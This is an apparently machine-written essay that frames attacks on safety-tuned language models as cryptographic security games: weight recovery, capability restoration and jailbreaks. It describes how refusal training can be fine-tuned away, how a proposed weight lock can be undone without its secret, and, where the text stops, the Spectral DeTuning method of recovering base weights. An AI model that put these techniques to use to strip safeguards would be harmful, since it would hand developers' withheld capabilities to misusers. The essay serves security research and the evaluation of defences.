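# Defining Security Goals for Aligned Models by What an Attacker Must Recover

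## How cryptographers define a break, and what safety fine-tuning changes

A large language model is a program that continues text using billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training. Developers usually start with pretraining on a very large body of text, which gives the model its general abilities, and then use safety fine-tuning to make it refuse or avoid harmful requests. Some attackers try to recover the weights from before fine-tuning. Others retrain the model until it will do a forbidden task, and others leave the weights unchanged and search for a prompt that produces a forbidden answer. People call the model "broken" in all of these cases, although the attackers obtain very different things.

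Cryptographers, who design and attack methods for protecting messages, had the same trouble with their own vocabulary. In *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988) complained that people called schemes "secure" without specifying the kind of attack, so it was unsurprising when unforeseen attacks broke them. The remedy was to grade attacks by what the attacker obtains: the secret key, a working copy of the cipher, or a single message. Applying these grades to safety-tuned models is a synthesis, because research on each kind of model attack developed separately, and it requires some background in both cryptography and safety fine-tuning.

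### Access, budget and goal

A cipher uses a secret key to turn a readable message, the plaintext, into an unreadable one, the ciphertext. Katz and Lindell, in *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, give every definition of security the same form: a scheme is secure if "no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break". Power covers both the actions open to the attacker and the amount of computation available to them. A security claim must therefore specify the attacker's access, computational limits and goal. The definition deliberately omits the attacker's strategy, because nobody can foresee it.

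Knudsen (1999), in *Contemporary Block Ciphers*, a lecture text on ciphers that encrypt a message in fixed-length blocks, describes attackers with increasing access to a cipher. The first has only intercepted ciphertexts. The second also has the plaintexts for some of them. The third can choose plaintexts and obtain their encryptions, and may pick each new plaintext after seeing the earlier answers. Knudsen grants that this last kind of access is often unrealistic, but designers still aim to withstand it because a cipher that does so also withstands attackers with less access. In every case, the attacker knows the cipher's whole design but not the key, a convention called Kerckhoffs's assumption.

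A security definition has to limit the attacker's budget, because any practical cipher can be broken by trying every key. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), for decades the most widely used block cipher, has a 56-bit key, so a search takes about 2⁵⁵ trials on average. Heninger's university lecture slides, *Block Ciphers and Pseudo-Random Functions*, estimate that this would take a single chip about 45 years. In 1993 Michael Wiener designed a $1 million machine that would run many chips in parallel and find a key in 3.5 hours. The design of DES stayed the same while attackers became able to afford more computing power, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, won a public DES challenge in 56 hours.

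Attacks also require data and memory as well as computation. Knudsen counts the data, encryptions and memory an attack needs and, as a rule of thumb, measures the attack by the largest of the three. The best analytic attack on DES that Heninger lists needs 2⁴⁴ plaintexts with their ciphertexts, which take 281 terabytes to store. An attack by Martin Hellman finds any DES key with about 2³⁸ encryptions, but first needs 2⁵⁶ encryptions of preparation. The preparation is done only once and works for every key, so whether to count it depends on who is attacking and how often.

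### Knudsen's five grades, with one small cipher

Knudsen also devised the usual grading of goals for block ciphers. *Block Ciphers*, Knudsen's 1994 doctoral thesis, had four grades, and the lectures, given in 1998 and printed in 1999, added a fifth at the bottom.

A toy cipher shows how they differ. Two correspondents agree on a passphrase. A one-way procedure, easy to run but infeasible to reverse, turns the passphrase into a table that pairs each of the 26 letters with a cipher letter. They use the table to encrypt their messages letter by letter. Suppose that the current passphrase turns Y into Q and N into X, and that the procedure has a flaw that prevents it from ever pairing a letter with itself.

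| Grade | What the attacker ends up with | In the letter cipher |
|---|---|---|
| Total break | The secret key | The passphrase |
| Global deduction | A procedure that does the same as the cipher, without the key | All 26 pairs of the table. Every message is now readable, and the passphrase is still unknown |
| Instance deduction | The plaintext of one intercepted ciphertext, which the sender did not supply | A one-letter reply, Q, has to mean Y or N. The attacker knows from an earlier message that X means N, so Q means Y. The other 24 letters stay unknown |
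| Information deduction | Some new information about the key, the plaintexts or the ciphertexts | The ciphertext XKKX hides a word with the letter pattern of NOON or DEED |
| Distinguishing | A way to tell the cipher from a randomly chosen scrambling | No letter ever encrypts to itself, which a random table would often allow |

Knudsen calls the list hierarchical because an attacker who can do what one row describes can also do everything in the rows below it. Someone with the passphrase can compute the table, and someone with the table can read the reply.

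In some real ciphers, an attacker can achieve a global deduction without a total break. Many ciphers derive a series of working keys, called round keys, from the main key, and some do this in a one-way fashion. An attacker who finds the round keys of such a cipher can encrypt and decrypt at will but cannot recover the main key from them. Heninger's slides make a related distinction between the games of target key recovery, where the attacker must find the exact key in use, and consistent key recovery, where any key that reproduces the examples the attacker has seen is enough.

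Researchers can easily state one of these goals but test for the other. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a test of whether AI models can break ciphers, has the model pick a security game and write a program that wins it. In one game, target key recovery, the stated goal is to recover the exact key, but the scoring checks whether the recovered key decrypts test ciphertexts correctly. In the letter cipher, a second passphrase that produced the same table would pass.

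How much a grade of break matters depends on how the cipher is used. If the correspondents only ever send one reply, Y or N, then an attacker reading that reply is as bad for them as an attacker learning the passphrase. Knudsen makes the same point about a cipher used only to send one key from one party to another. Some ciphers are so weak that a lesser break immediately gives the attacker a greater one. Julius Caesar is said to have shifted every letter three places along the alphabet, and anyone who learns the plaintext of a single letter of such a message can work out the key.

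The letter cipher can also be broken without any skill. An attacker who can choose plaintexts requests the encryptions of A to Z and has the whole substitution table. Knudsen's thesis notes that every block cipher is open to this kind of global deduction, because an attacker can collect every plaintext-ciphertext pair. That takes only 26 pairs for the letter cipher, but 2⁶⁴ for a cipher with 64-bit blocks.

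### Forged signatures

Knudsen's thesis credits its grading to an earlier one that Goldwasser and colleagues developed for digital signatures. A signer computes a digital signature from a message with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the signature is the signer's. An attacker tries to forge a signature, which means producing a valid one that the signer never gave.

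Goldwasser and colleagues list four outcomes, from most to least severe. In a total break, the attacker computes the secret key. In a universal forgery, the attacker finds an efficient procedure that signs as well as the signer's own, possibly using different secret information. In a selective forgery, the attacker signs a particular message fixed in advance. In an existential forgery, the attacker produces a valid signature for at least one message but cannot control which, so the message may be gibberish.

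The paper lists the kinds of access an attacker may have separately. The attacker may have only the public key, may have seen signatures on messages chosen by someone else, or may be able to have messages signed on request. The strongest attack is the adaptive chosen-message attack, in which each request can depend on the signatures already received. The paper gives the example of a notary public, who is exposed to this attack because notaries must sign more or less whatever people bring in.

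The paper sorts the signature schemes of its day by these two lists. One scheme, by Ong, Schnorr and Shamir, had a proof that a total break is as hard as factoring large numbers, even with an adaptive chosen-message attack. John Pollard then found a way to sign any given message using only the public key. The proof remained correct, because it showed only that recovering the secret is hard, and Pollard's method did not recover it.

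Rabin's signature scheme shows that security also depends on the attacker's access. Its signatures are square roots modulo a large number n, the product of two primes that the signer keeps secret. For an attacker who only sees signed messages, selective forgery is as hard as factoring n. An attacker who can choose messages can pick a random x and ask for a signature on x². Half the time, the returned root reveals a prime factor of n, which is a total break.

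### Why the weakest break gives the strongest definition

An attacker who recovers the secret key, which is a total break, can sign any message. If no attacker can forge a signature on even one useless message, which is called existential forgery, then no attacker can carry out the worse attacks either. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore say that it is better to prove a scheme free of existential forgery than to prove that nobody can totally break it. Rogaway (2004), in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, gives the general rule that a definition is strong if the attacker's task looks easy, and that a scheme that meets a strong definition also meets the weaker ones.

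A scheme can be insecure even if no attacker can recover its key. Katz and Lindell imagine an encryption scheme that ignores its key and outputs the plaintext. An attacker cannot find the key from the ciphertext but can read the entire message. Heninger gives a less absurd example, a cipher that leaves the first half of each block unencrypted and encrypts the second half with AES, the modern standard. Its key is exactly as hard to recover as an AES key.

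It is also not enough to require that an attacker cannot recover the plaintext, rather than the key. Katz and Lindell describe the successive definitions of secure encryption that their students tend to propose. One requires that nobody can recover the whole plaintext, but a scheme could meet it while revealing 90% of an employment contract, which may well include the salary. Under a stricter definition, nobody can recover any single character, yet a scheme could still leak whether the salary is above $100,000. The final definition requires that an attacker cannot compute any function of the plaintext from the ciphertext.

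Strong definitions can demand more security than an application needs. Goldwasser and colleagues concede that an existential forgery on a nonsense message "may only be a minor nuisance", and Katz and Lindell warn that the most secure scheme may not be the wisest choice where a weaker one suffices and runs faster. Rogaway answers that a simple, pessimistic definition is still worthwhile for basic components, because people can build on them without working out how each new use might go wrong. That argument is persuasive for ciphers, where good designs seem to meet the pessimistic definition, but it would be much less persuasive in a field where nothing met it.

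Preventing the weakest break prevents the worse ones only against attackers with the same access and the same budget. Katz and Lindell describe encryption schemes with valid security proofs that engineers then put on smart cards. Attackers measured how much power the card drew while encrypting and worked out the key from that. The proofs covered attackers who see messages, but not attackers who can also measure power use.

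### Games and advantage

Cryptographers state security claims as games, procedures that fix the attacker's access and the condition for winning. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, lays out the standard parts. A challenger sets up the scheme, usually by generating keys. The attacker then sends queries to an oracle, which represents whatever access the attacker has. For example, the oracle might encrypt any plaintext on request. At the end, the attacker submits an output, and a fixed rule decides whether that output wins.

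Winning sometimes is not impressive in itself, since a coin toss will guess a hidden bit half the time. The measure of success is the advantage, which compares the attacker with a stated baseline:

Adv(A) = Pr[attacker A succeeds] − Pr[baseline succeeds]

The baseline depends on the game. It is ½ when the attacker must guess which of two messages was encrypted. Heninger sets it at zero for key recovery, so the advantage is the chance of winning. When the attacker must tell a cipher from a random scrambling, "success" means answering "cipher", and the baseline is how often the same attacker gives that answer when the oracle is using a random scrambling.

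An attacker's advantage means almost nothing unless the query budget is stated with it. To attack the flawed letter cipher, the attacker asks for the encryption of all 26 letters and answers "cipher" if none comes back unchanged. The attacker always gives that answer for the real cipher, but also gives it for about 37% of random tables, so the advantage is 1 − 0.37, or 0.63. With a budget of one query, the advantage drops to about 0.04, because a random table returns a given letter unchanged only one time in 26.

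Cryptographers have two conventions for how small an advantage has to be. The older one, which Goldwasser and colleagues follow, lets the key length grow. The attacker may use any amount of time polynomial in that length, and a forgery counts as a break if it succeeds with probability at least one over some polynomial. Rogaway prefers concrete security, which gives the advantage as a number for a given amount of resources and leaves the user to decide whether that is good enough. Heninger's example is "80-bit security", where an attacker limited to 2⁸⁰⁻ⁿ steps and queries has an advantage of at most 2⁻ⁿ. With 2⁶⁰ steps, the advantage is at most about one in a million. Rogaway observes that block ciphers rarely have a natural length to let grow. A released language model has none, so the concrete convention fits it better.

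*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) presents a security game for AI models in which the attacker wins if the model's result fails a rule φ. The attacker's advantage is measured against how often a baseline adversary, which can only supply the model's prompt and context, gets an invalid result.

### Base models, aligned models and the difference between them

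A language model's weights are numbers arranged in large tables called matrices. Running the model means multiplying its input through one matrix after another, with some simple operations in between. Training adjusts these numbers in small steps to improve the model's output on the training examples.

The base model is the model after pretraining and before any safety fine-tuning. It has learned to continue text of every kind, including text that explains how to do harm. Safety fine-tuning is further training to make a model refuse or avoid harmful requests. The aligned model is the resulting model that the developer releases or serves. "Aligned" means only that a model has gone through this training, however well the training worked. If W is a matrix in the base model and W′ is the same matrix in the aligned model, fine-tuning changed it by W′ − W.

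A developer can let that change touch every entry freely. For large models this is expensive, and *LoRA* (2021) introduced a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which has become very common. It freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the change:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has 16,777,216 entries. The update to W is the product of B, which has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A, which has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The number 8 is the rank of the update. Both 4,096 and 8 are example values from *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023). Together, B and A have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 entries, 1/256 as many as W. The reduction grows with the size of the matrix. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, *LoRA* reports 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters.

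Although B and A contain few trainable numbers, their product BA can change every entry of W. Each column of the change must be a mixture of the same eight columns, and an attacker trying to recover W can use that constraint. As with the passphrase, recovering the result doesn't reveal what produced it. Many different pairs of B and A have the same product, so an attacker could recover the change perfectly and still not know which pair the developer trained.

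*DAgent* (2025), a paper on a system that writes data reports, briefly mentions two forms in which a developer can ship the result. The developer can merge the update, so that users get only W′, or keep B and A in a separate file that plugs into the frozen model at run time. If the safety training is in the plug-in and users have both files, they can get the base model back by not loading the plug-in. Exact-weight recovery, the reconstruction of the base model's weights to within a stated error, is therefore a nontrivial problem only for the merged form, and only if the developer has not published the base model.

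The comparison with ciphers is loose here because fine-tuning does not encrypt the original weights W, and no key turns W′ back into W. An attacker may also not want W. Capability restoration means ending with a model that performs a forbidden task at a stated level, and any weights that achieve this will do, including W. A behavioural jailbreak gets forbidden output from the aligned model only by choosing its inputs, so it needs no new weights. The next section defines separate games for these goals. Research on model extraction, where the attacker wants a copy of a model that someone else is serving, provides another grading.

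### Downloadable weights and access through an interface

Some developers publish an aligned model's weights for anyone to download. Anyone who has the weights can read and change them, train the model further, and run it as often as their hardware allows. The developer can't monitor this or take the copy back. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and offer an interface through which users send text and get text back. These developers can log, limit and filter requests, and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Some interfaces give users intermediate access, either by also returning the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words or by letting customers submit training examples to fine-tune a model whose weights they never see.

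The attacker's access and goal are separate parts of the definition for aligned models, just as they are for ciphers. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, defines a jailbreak as an attack on a deployed, aligned model in which the parameters stay fixed and the attacker manipulates only the prompts. An attacker who can only send prompts has no other way to elicit forbidden output. An attacker who has downloaded the weights might study them to find a better prompt, and that would still be a jailbreak by this definition, even though the attacker has much more access.

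Making weights downloadable changes what secrecy can protect. A cipher stays secure after its whole design is published because the key remains secret. A developer who publishes W′ and withholds W also keeps a secret, and can sensibly ask how hard W is to recover, but the model's refusals don't depend on any secret value. An attacker with enough data and computation could in any case train a new model from scratch, which is the counterpart of trying every key. A promise that a downloadable model will keep refusing after somebody retrains it must therefore give a figure for the data and computation the attacker can use.

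## Three attacker goals written as security games

A security claim about an aligned model, like one about a cipher, has to state the attacker's access, budget and goal. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences in machine learning, calls this a threat model. It argues that without one, a claimed defence is often either impossible or trivial to refute. The developer can dismiss any successful attack as outside the claim, and a critic can cite an attack that no defence could stop.

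No published paper appears to define exact-weight recovery, capability restoration and behavioural jailbreaks together. Different research groups have defined each goal separately, often mentioning one of the others only to exclude it. The definitions can be written in one notation fairly easily, but cryptographers take a secret key and an obvious baseline for granted, and both are hard to find for aligned models.

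### The winning conditions

All three games follow the same steps. A challenger holds the base model's weights W and fine-tunes them for safety to get the aligned model's weights W′. The attacker receives a stated kind of access and a stated budget, then submits something. The challenger applies a fixed rule to decide whether the attacker wins.

| Goal | What the attacker submits | When the attacker wins |
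|---|---|---|
| Exact-weight recovery | A set of weights, Ŵ | Σⱼ ‖Wⱼ − Ŵⱼ‖ < ε, where j runs over the matrices that fine-tuning changed |
| Capability restoration | A model, M | M scores at least s on the forbidden task, its general ability is at most u below the aligned model's, and the attacker stayed within the budget |
| Behavioural jailbreak | A prompt and its context | The challenger runs W′ on them and the output fails φ |

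The condition for exact-weight recovery comes from *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024). The attacker has several models fine-tuned from the same base, but not the base itself, and must recover the base model's weight matrices to within a total error of ε. The paper contrasts this with earlier attacks that restored a model's capabilities but not its weights. The next section covers the paper's method, Spectral DeTuning.

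The tolerance ε should be smaller than the distance between W and W′, because fine-tuning may move the weights only slightly, and an attacker could otherwise win by submitting W′ unchanged. It should also be smaller than the error from averaging the available fine-tuned models. In a test on an image classifier, Horwitz and colleagues found that this average was slightly closer to the base than the individual models were. They report the average logarithm of each matrix's error, so that a few badly recovered matrices don't dominate the total. This is a sensible way to compare methods, but an attack can do well on this measure with one matrix still wrong, which the formal definition would not allow.

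The definition of capability restoration draws on more than one paper. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), the attacker has unrestricted access to the weights and tries to produce a model that does badly on a safety measure, within a limit such as 500 steps of fine-tuning. In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) fix the performance level instead. They define the least compute needed to reach that level on a task, over every strategy the attacker could actually carry out. An attacker can win the restoration game exactly when this minimum is within the budget. They measure compute in GPU-hours and include failed attempts, so if an attacker has to try twenty learning rates, all twenty runs count. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo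 and colleagues (2026) count training updates instead, which gives the hitting time.

The utility bound u comes from *TamperBench*, a standard set of tampering tests by Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026). They count a model as successfully tampered with if it complies with more harmful requests and keeps most of its general ability. In their experiments, it may lose at most 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without this bound, the search for the most harmful result can select a model that agrees to everything but is too incompetent to help anyone. Relaxing the bound from 10% to 20% raised harmfulness scores, sharply for two small Qwen3 models.

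Hossain and colleagues concede that a successful attack might not need a utility bound in general. Their harmfulness score rates whether an answer is compliant, specific and convincing, and a confident wrong answer can be all three. The utility bound partly compensates for this. If s instead measured how correctly the model did the forbidden task, an incompetent model would fail even without the bound, and an attacker who wanted a model for just one purpose would not care if it had forgotten everything else. The bound is therefore most useful when the test measures willingness rather than ability.

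The restoration game also requires the aligned model to score below s at the start. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that two Claude models with strong safety training answered more than 99.9% of the questions in a leading misuse dataset without refusing. Safety fine-tuning withholds very little on a test like that, so an attacker has very little to restore.

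### A general game for AI systems

The jailbreak game is adapted from *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*. The paper describes any AI system as an "AIOracle" with two phases. In the learning phase, one or more rounds of training produce a model. In the inference phase, the model takes a prompt and a context and returns a result. The context is whatever else the model receives, such as the developer's instructions, retrieved documents or tool output. Two learning rounds, pretraining and then safety fine-tuning, are enough for an aligned model.

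A set called ATK lists the attacker's powers as flags, and the game runs as follows.

1. At the start of each learning round, the challenger draws training data from the mass of data that exists in the world.
2. If ATK contains see_model for the previous round, the attacker sees the model as it then stands.
3. The attacker proposes replacement training data. The challenger uses it if ATK contains inject_learn for this round and otherwise keeps the original data.
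4. The challenger trains the model and moves on to the next round.
5. After the last round, an attacker with the final see_model flag receives the finished model. An attacker with the black_box flag can send it queries and read the results.
6. The attacker submits a prompt and a context. Without the inject_infer flag, the challenger blanks out the context and keeps only the prompt.
7. The challenger runs the model. The attacker loses if the result satisfies φ or if a second rule, ψ, marks the win as trivial, and otherwise wins.

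In the paper's example of a trivial win, an attacker trains the model to believe that elephants can fly and then asks it whether they can. The rule ψ determines whether a win is trivial based on how the attacker changed the training data and on the final prompt, context and result. If the attacker did not change the training data, no win is trivial.

The attacker's advantage is

Adv = Pr[attacker wins] − (1 − p)

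where p is the model's completeness, the probability that it gives a valid result when nobody has tampered with it or studied it. If a model gives invalid results 2% of the time anyway and an attacker's prompts produce them 30% of the time, the advantage is 0.28. The model is secure if no efficient attacker's advantage exceeds a chosen limit. "Efficient" means polynomial time, so for a released model a concrete budget has to take its place.

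Two parts of this definition need changing before it describes jailbreaks well. First, the rule φ covers helpfulness as well as harmlessness, so an attacker wins by getting the model to make an arithmetic error. The paper allows separate rules for the two, and the jailbreak game should keep only the rule about harm. Second, judging whether an output breaks even that rule is difficult, and the paper states that nobody can implement φ as a program.

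The baseline can also make a badly broken model count as secure. The formal definition of p covers every efficient way of choosing a prompt and context without access to the model, including the worst. Copying a well-known jailbreak prompt from a website is one such way. If that prompt works nearly every time, p falls almost to zero and the baseline rises almost to one, so a real attacker can gain hardly any advantage. It would be better to set the baseline at the model's failure rate on a fixed sample of ordinary requests, as the phrase "ordinary error rate" suggests.

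### What the game covers and what it lacks

With those changes, the AIOracle game can express a behavioural jailbreak under many kinds of access.

| Attacker's situation | Flags |
|---|---|
| Chats with a served model | black_box |
| Also controls a web page or document that the model reads | black_box, inject_infer |
| Has downloaded the aligned model | see_model for the last round |
| Has downloaded the base model | see_model for the pretraining round |
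| Has planted text in the training data | inject_learn for that round |

The paper acknowledges that the game has no flag for access between seeing the full weights and not seeing them at all. An interface that returns the probabilities of possible next words would need one. A service that lets customers fine-tune a model could be treated as an extra learning round in which the attacker supplies the data, but this makes ψ awkward to define. A customer who trains the model on forbidden answers and then asks for them has done much the same as the attacker with the elephants, but the developer of the service wants to prevent this, so ψ could not just exclude it as trivial.

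The current game does not cover exact-weight recovery or capability restoration, because the attacker can submit only a prompt and a context. An attacker who has downloaded the weights can retrain them, but the challenger still runs its own unaltered copy. This suits jailbreaks, which have to work on the model as released. For the other two goals, the attacker must be able to submit weights or a model, and the challenger needs corresponding rules for distance, score and utility. The game must also count the computation spent on training.

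For weight recovery, the AIOracle's learning rounds must also branch after pretraining instead of forming a single chain, because Horwitz and colleagues give their attacker several models fine-tuned from one base.

For capability restoration, the challenger should write the test prompts and state the forbidden task plainly. If the attacker could write them, the aligned model with a clever prompt attached would count as a restored capability, and the game would test for little more than a jailbreak.

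### Goals and access vary separately

Goldwasser and colleagues listed kinds of attack and kinds of break separately for signatures. In *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1998) turned this separation into a method for defining the security of encryption, which they credit to a suggestion by the cryptographer Moni Naor. Each definition pairs one attacker goal with one kind of attack. The attacker wants either to learn something about a hidden message or to turn its ciphertext into another whose message has a known relation to the original, such as being larger by one. Bellare, Desai and colleagues combined these two goals with three levels of access to get six definitions, then worked out whether meeting each one guarantees meeting each of the others.

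Whether protection against one goal implies protection against another depends on the attacker's access. Suppose an attacker can request the decryption of any ciphertext except the target, even after seeing the target. A scheme that prevents this attacker from learning anything about the message also prevents the attacker from altering it in a meaningful way. This implication fails if the attacker can request decryptions only before seeing the target. Bellare and colleagues construct a scheme that hides messages from such an attacker but lets the attacker alter them. A claim that resistance to one attack on an aligned model implies resistance to another should therefore state the attacker's access in both cases.

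Research on language models already separates goals from access, though less formally. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak attacks, gives the attacker a single goal, to craft inputs that produce harmful content, and considers it under two kinds of access. One attacker sees only inputs and outputs, while the other has the weights and can use them to optimise a prompt. The review excludes attackers who fine-tune the model or write the first words of its answer. Writing those first words doesn't change the weights, so it is still a behavioural jailbreak by the definition used here, and excluding it narrows the attacker's access without changing the goal.

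Attackers trying to restore a capability can also have different kinds of access. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes attackers who can edit the weights directly from those who can only upload data to a fine-tuning service and observe the results. It lists the attacker's knowledge separately, including whether they know what defences are in place.

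A definition can combine any attacker goal with any kind of access, though some combinations are much easier for the attacker than others. Some kinds of access also include others. Bellare and colleagues note that anyone with a public key can encrypt whatever they like, so the attacker must have that power in every definition for public-key encryption. Similarly, anyone who downloads a model can also query it.

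### Three hard cases

Fine-tuning that only removes refusals counts as capability restoration, even though the model could already do the forbidden task and the retraining, which may take only a few minutes, adds no new ability. The attacker ends up with a different model that will do the task for anyone who asks plainly, whereas a jailbreak leaves the model unchanged.

The difference between refusing a task and being unable to do it matters when testing an attack, though. Hossain and colleagues concentrate on safeguards that train a model to refuse, but also mention keeping it ignorant. Retraining might make an ignorant model willing without making it competent. The attack would then pass a test of compliance but fail a test of whether the model can do the task.

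Attacks that alter a model's internal activations while it runs, without changing its weights, also count as tampering here, because the attacker does more than choose an input. The submitted "model" must therefore include any such alterations along with the weights.

**Theft of the aligned weights.** Suppose a thief copies an aligned model's weights from the developer's own servers. The thief has not yet won any of the three games, although most people would call this a serious breach. The stolen weights are W′, not W. The model still refuses forbidden requests, and the thief hasn't found a prompt that gets around the refusals.

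A thief who could only chat with the model before stealing its weights can now retrain it or use the weights to search for prompts. The AIOracle game fixes the attacker's flags in advance, so it does not describe an attacker who gains new access partway through. A developer who withholds the weights can address this by making two claims, one for attackers who have only the interface and another for attackers who have the leaked weights.

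**A base model that is already public.** If anyone can download W, exact-weight recovery takes no skill. Horwitz and colleagues tested their method on three widely used models, including the language model Mistral-7B-v0.1, whose original weights are public. This was a reasonable way to measure the method, because they needed the true weights to check their answers.

Capability restoration gets easier too, because the attacker can start from the base model and ignore the aligned one. This is clearest in Sakamoto and colleagues' definition of a "locked" model, which requires that adapting the locked model to any new task take at least κ times the resources needed to adapt the original, with κ greater than 1. If the original is public, the attacker can adapt that instead, so κ cannot exceed 1 however good the lock is. Behavioural jailbreaks are the exception, because the attacker must still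 get the forbidden output from the aligned model, though having the base model might help in finding a prompt.

### What plays the part of the key

In a cryptographic game, the challenger holds a secret that the attacker must not be able to predict, so Goldwasser and colleagues require keys to be generated randomly. *CryptanalysisBench* also uses randomness when testing attacks. It reruns each submitted attack with new random values, so a program that has only memorised one key will fail.

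In exact-weight recovery, the base weights W are a kind of secret. But unlike a cryptographic key, W is enormous, training rather than chance determined most of what matters about it, and W′ closely approximates it. The challenger can't draw a fresh W without paying for another pretraining run. Researchers can try an attack on several base models, but this is a much weaker test than trying an attack on a cipher with thousands of random keys.

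Behavioural jailbreaks involve no secret. Once somebody has found a prompt that works, a one-line attacker that prints it will win every time without any further search. A cipher withstands this kind of attacker because its key can change, which makes a memorised key useless. An aligned model stays the same from one attack to the next, so if even one reliable jailbreak prompt exists, the model can't be secure against every possible attacker. A developer can reasonably claim, at most, that such prompts are hard to find.

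Sakamoto and colleagues tried to give capability restoration something like a key. Their locking mechanism may use private information, and the attacker knows how the mechanism works but not the private information, as Kerckhoffs's assumption requires. One simple lock they consider acts on two weight matrices that the model applies in succession, P and then Q. The developer picks a secret invertible matrix K and publishes KP and QK⁻¹ instead. The model behaves exactly as before, since

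(QK⁻¹)(KP) = QP

but a badly behaved K can make the separate matrices much harder to train. K looks very much like a key. Unfortunately, the attacker can multiply the two published matrices together, at which point K cancels out, and then split the product again by a standard method that gives well-behaved matrices. The attacker has removed the lock without ever learning K. A secret protects a model only if the attacker needs it to undo the protection.

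Their own proposal relies on structure instead, replacing parts of the model with deeper networks that take little more compute to run but far more to train. They assume that the attacker's budget is much smaller than the cost of pretraining an equivalent model or of training one on the locked model's outputs, and accept that no defence works against an attacker who can afford either. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* makes a similar assumption.

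The cost of a replacement model thus partly serves the purpose of key length, by limiting how much any defence can require an attacker to spend. It is a poor substitute because a model developer can't double what it costs someone else to train a similar model, and that cost tends to fall as hardware and training methods improve. A cipher's designer, by contrast, can double the work of an exhaustive search by adding one bit to the key, with almost no extra effort.

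### Which baseline to subtract

The ordinary error rate is a reasonable baseline for asking whether a safeguard failed. It says nothing about whether the failure helped the attacker, who might have obtained the same answer elsewhere. Brown and colleagues propose a different subtraction, which they call misuse uplift:

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

Here T is a set of harmful tasks. r_attack is the share of these tasks that the attacker completes correctly by attacking a strong model with safeguards, and r_weak is the share that a weaker model without them completes when asked directly.

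The two baselines can give very different estimates of how much attackers gain. Suppose attacks on a guarded model complete 70% of the tasks, the same model completes 2% without an attack, and an unguarded model that anyone can download completes 65%. The attackers gain 68 percentage points over the guarded model's ordinary behaviour, but only 5 over the downloadable model. Both comparisons need the same scoring rule, because an output can break the rule φ and still be useless for the task.

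Many tests can show little uplift. Brown and colleagues found that web searches and open models without safeguards were enough to solve most existing safety tasks. They therefore generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept those that safety-trained models refused, that two weaker models usually got wrong, and on which several strong, willing models agreed. Only 50 biology questions met all three criteria, along with some on cybersecurity. The baseline on such questions should be close to guessing, so a correct answer from the guarded model is a real gain.

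But this baseline changes over time. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) observes that downloadable models seem to match or surpass proprietary ones in some domains, and Hossain and colleagues put the general gap at only several months. If an unrestricted model of equal ability is available, attacking a guarded model provides no uplift, even if the attack fully succeeds. That doesn't make the guarded model more secure, just as publishing a message elsewhere doesn't fix a cipher that leaks it.

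The definition of capability restoration creates this problem because it does not require the submitted model M to descend from the aligned one. An attacker could download somebody else's unrestricted model, submit it and win. Requiring M to start from W′ would rule this out, but real attackers do have that option. A better measure is how many resources the aligned model saves them, which is the amount needed to reach the score s by the easiest other route minus the amount needed to reach it from W′. If the saving is zero or negative, the release has not made that task any easier.

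Uplift is the right quantity for deciding whether a release makes the world more dangerous, but it is a bad measure of a safeguard. Each developer could excuse a weak safeguard by pointing to the others' models, and the baseline those models set will rarely fall because nobody can recall published weights. A security claim should therefore report the attack's raw success rate next to the model's ordinary failure rate, and report uplift separately, with the name of the alternative model and the date of the comparison.

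## Recovering the exact weights from before fine-tuning

In 2024, Horwitz and colleagues showed that an attacker can sometimes recover a base model's weights from fine-tuned versions of it. Developers who publish an aligned model and withhold its base usually assume that nobody can do this. The attack, Spectral DeTuning, was the first of its kind. It requires no training data and doesn't run the models it attacks, but it needs several models fine-tuned from the same base, each by a low-rank update.

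### Why one released model is not enough

The attacker holds n sibling models, fine-tuned from one hidden base, with the low-rank updates already merged in. For every weight matrix, the attacker therefore sees only the sums

W′ᵢ = W + Mᵢ, where Mᵢ has rank at most r.

With a single sibling, the attacker could subtract any low-rank matrix and call the result the base. The fine-tuning update might still be recognisable by its shape. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) studied "intruder dimensions", which are strong directions in a fine-tuned matrix that the pretrained matrix lacked. Removing the strongest intruder from every matrix did not restore the pretrained weights. Some matrices had no intruder, others could have several, and the intruders partly overlapped with the base's own directions. The researchers also had the pretrained weights for comparison, which an attacker would not have.

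Having several models fine-tuned from the same W narrows down the candidates for W, because W must differ from each model's weights by a low-rank matrix, and most candidates do not.

### The objective and the two steps

Spectral DeTuning looks for a shared matrix Ŵ and one low-rank matrix for each sibling that together come as close as possible to the released weights:

minimise Σᵢ ‖W′ᵢ − (Ŵ + Mᵢ)‖², subject to rank Mᵢ ≤ r

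Finding Ŵ and the updates together is hard, but if either is fixed, an exact formula gives the best value of the other. The algorithm therefore alternates between solving for Ŵ and solving for the updates.

1. Set Ŵ to the average of the released matrices.
2. Keep Ŵ fixed and estimate each update. Singular value decomposition splits the difference W′ᵢ − Ŵ into rank-one pieces, ordered by size. The sum of the r largest pieces is the closest matrix of rank r, and this becomes Mᵢ.
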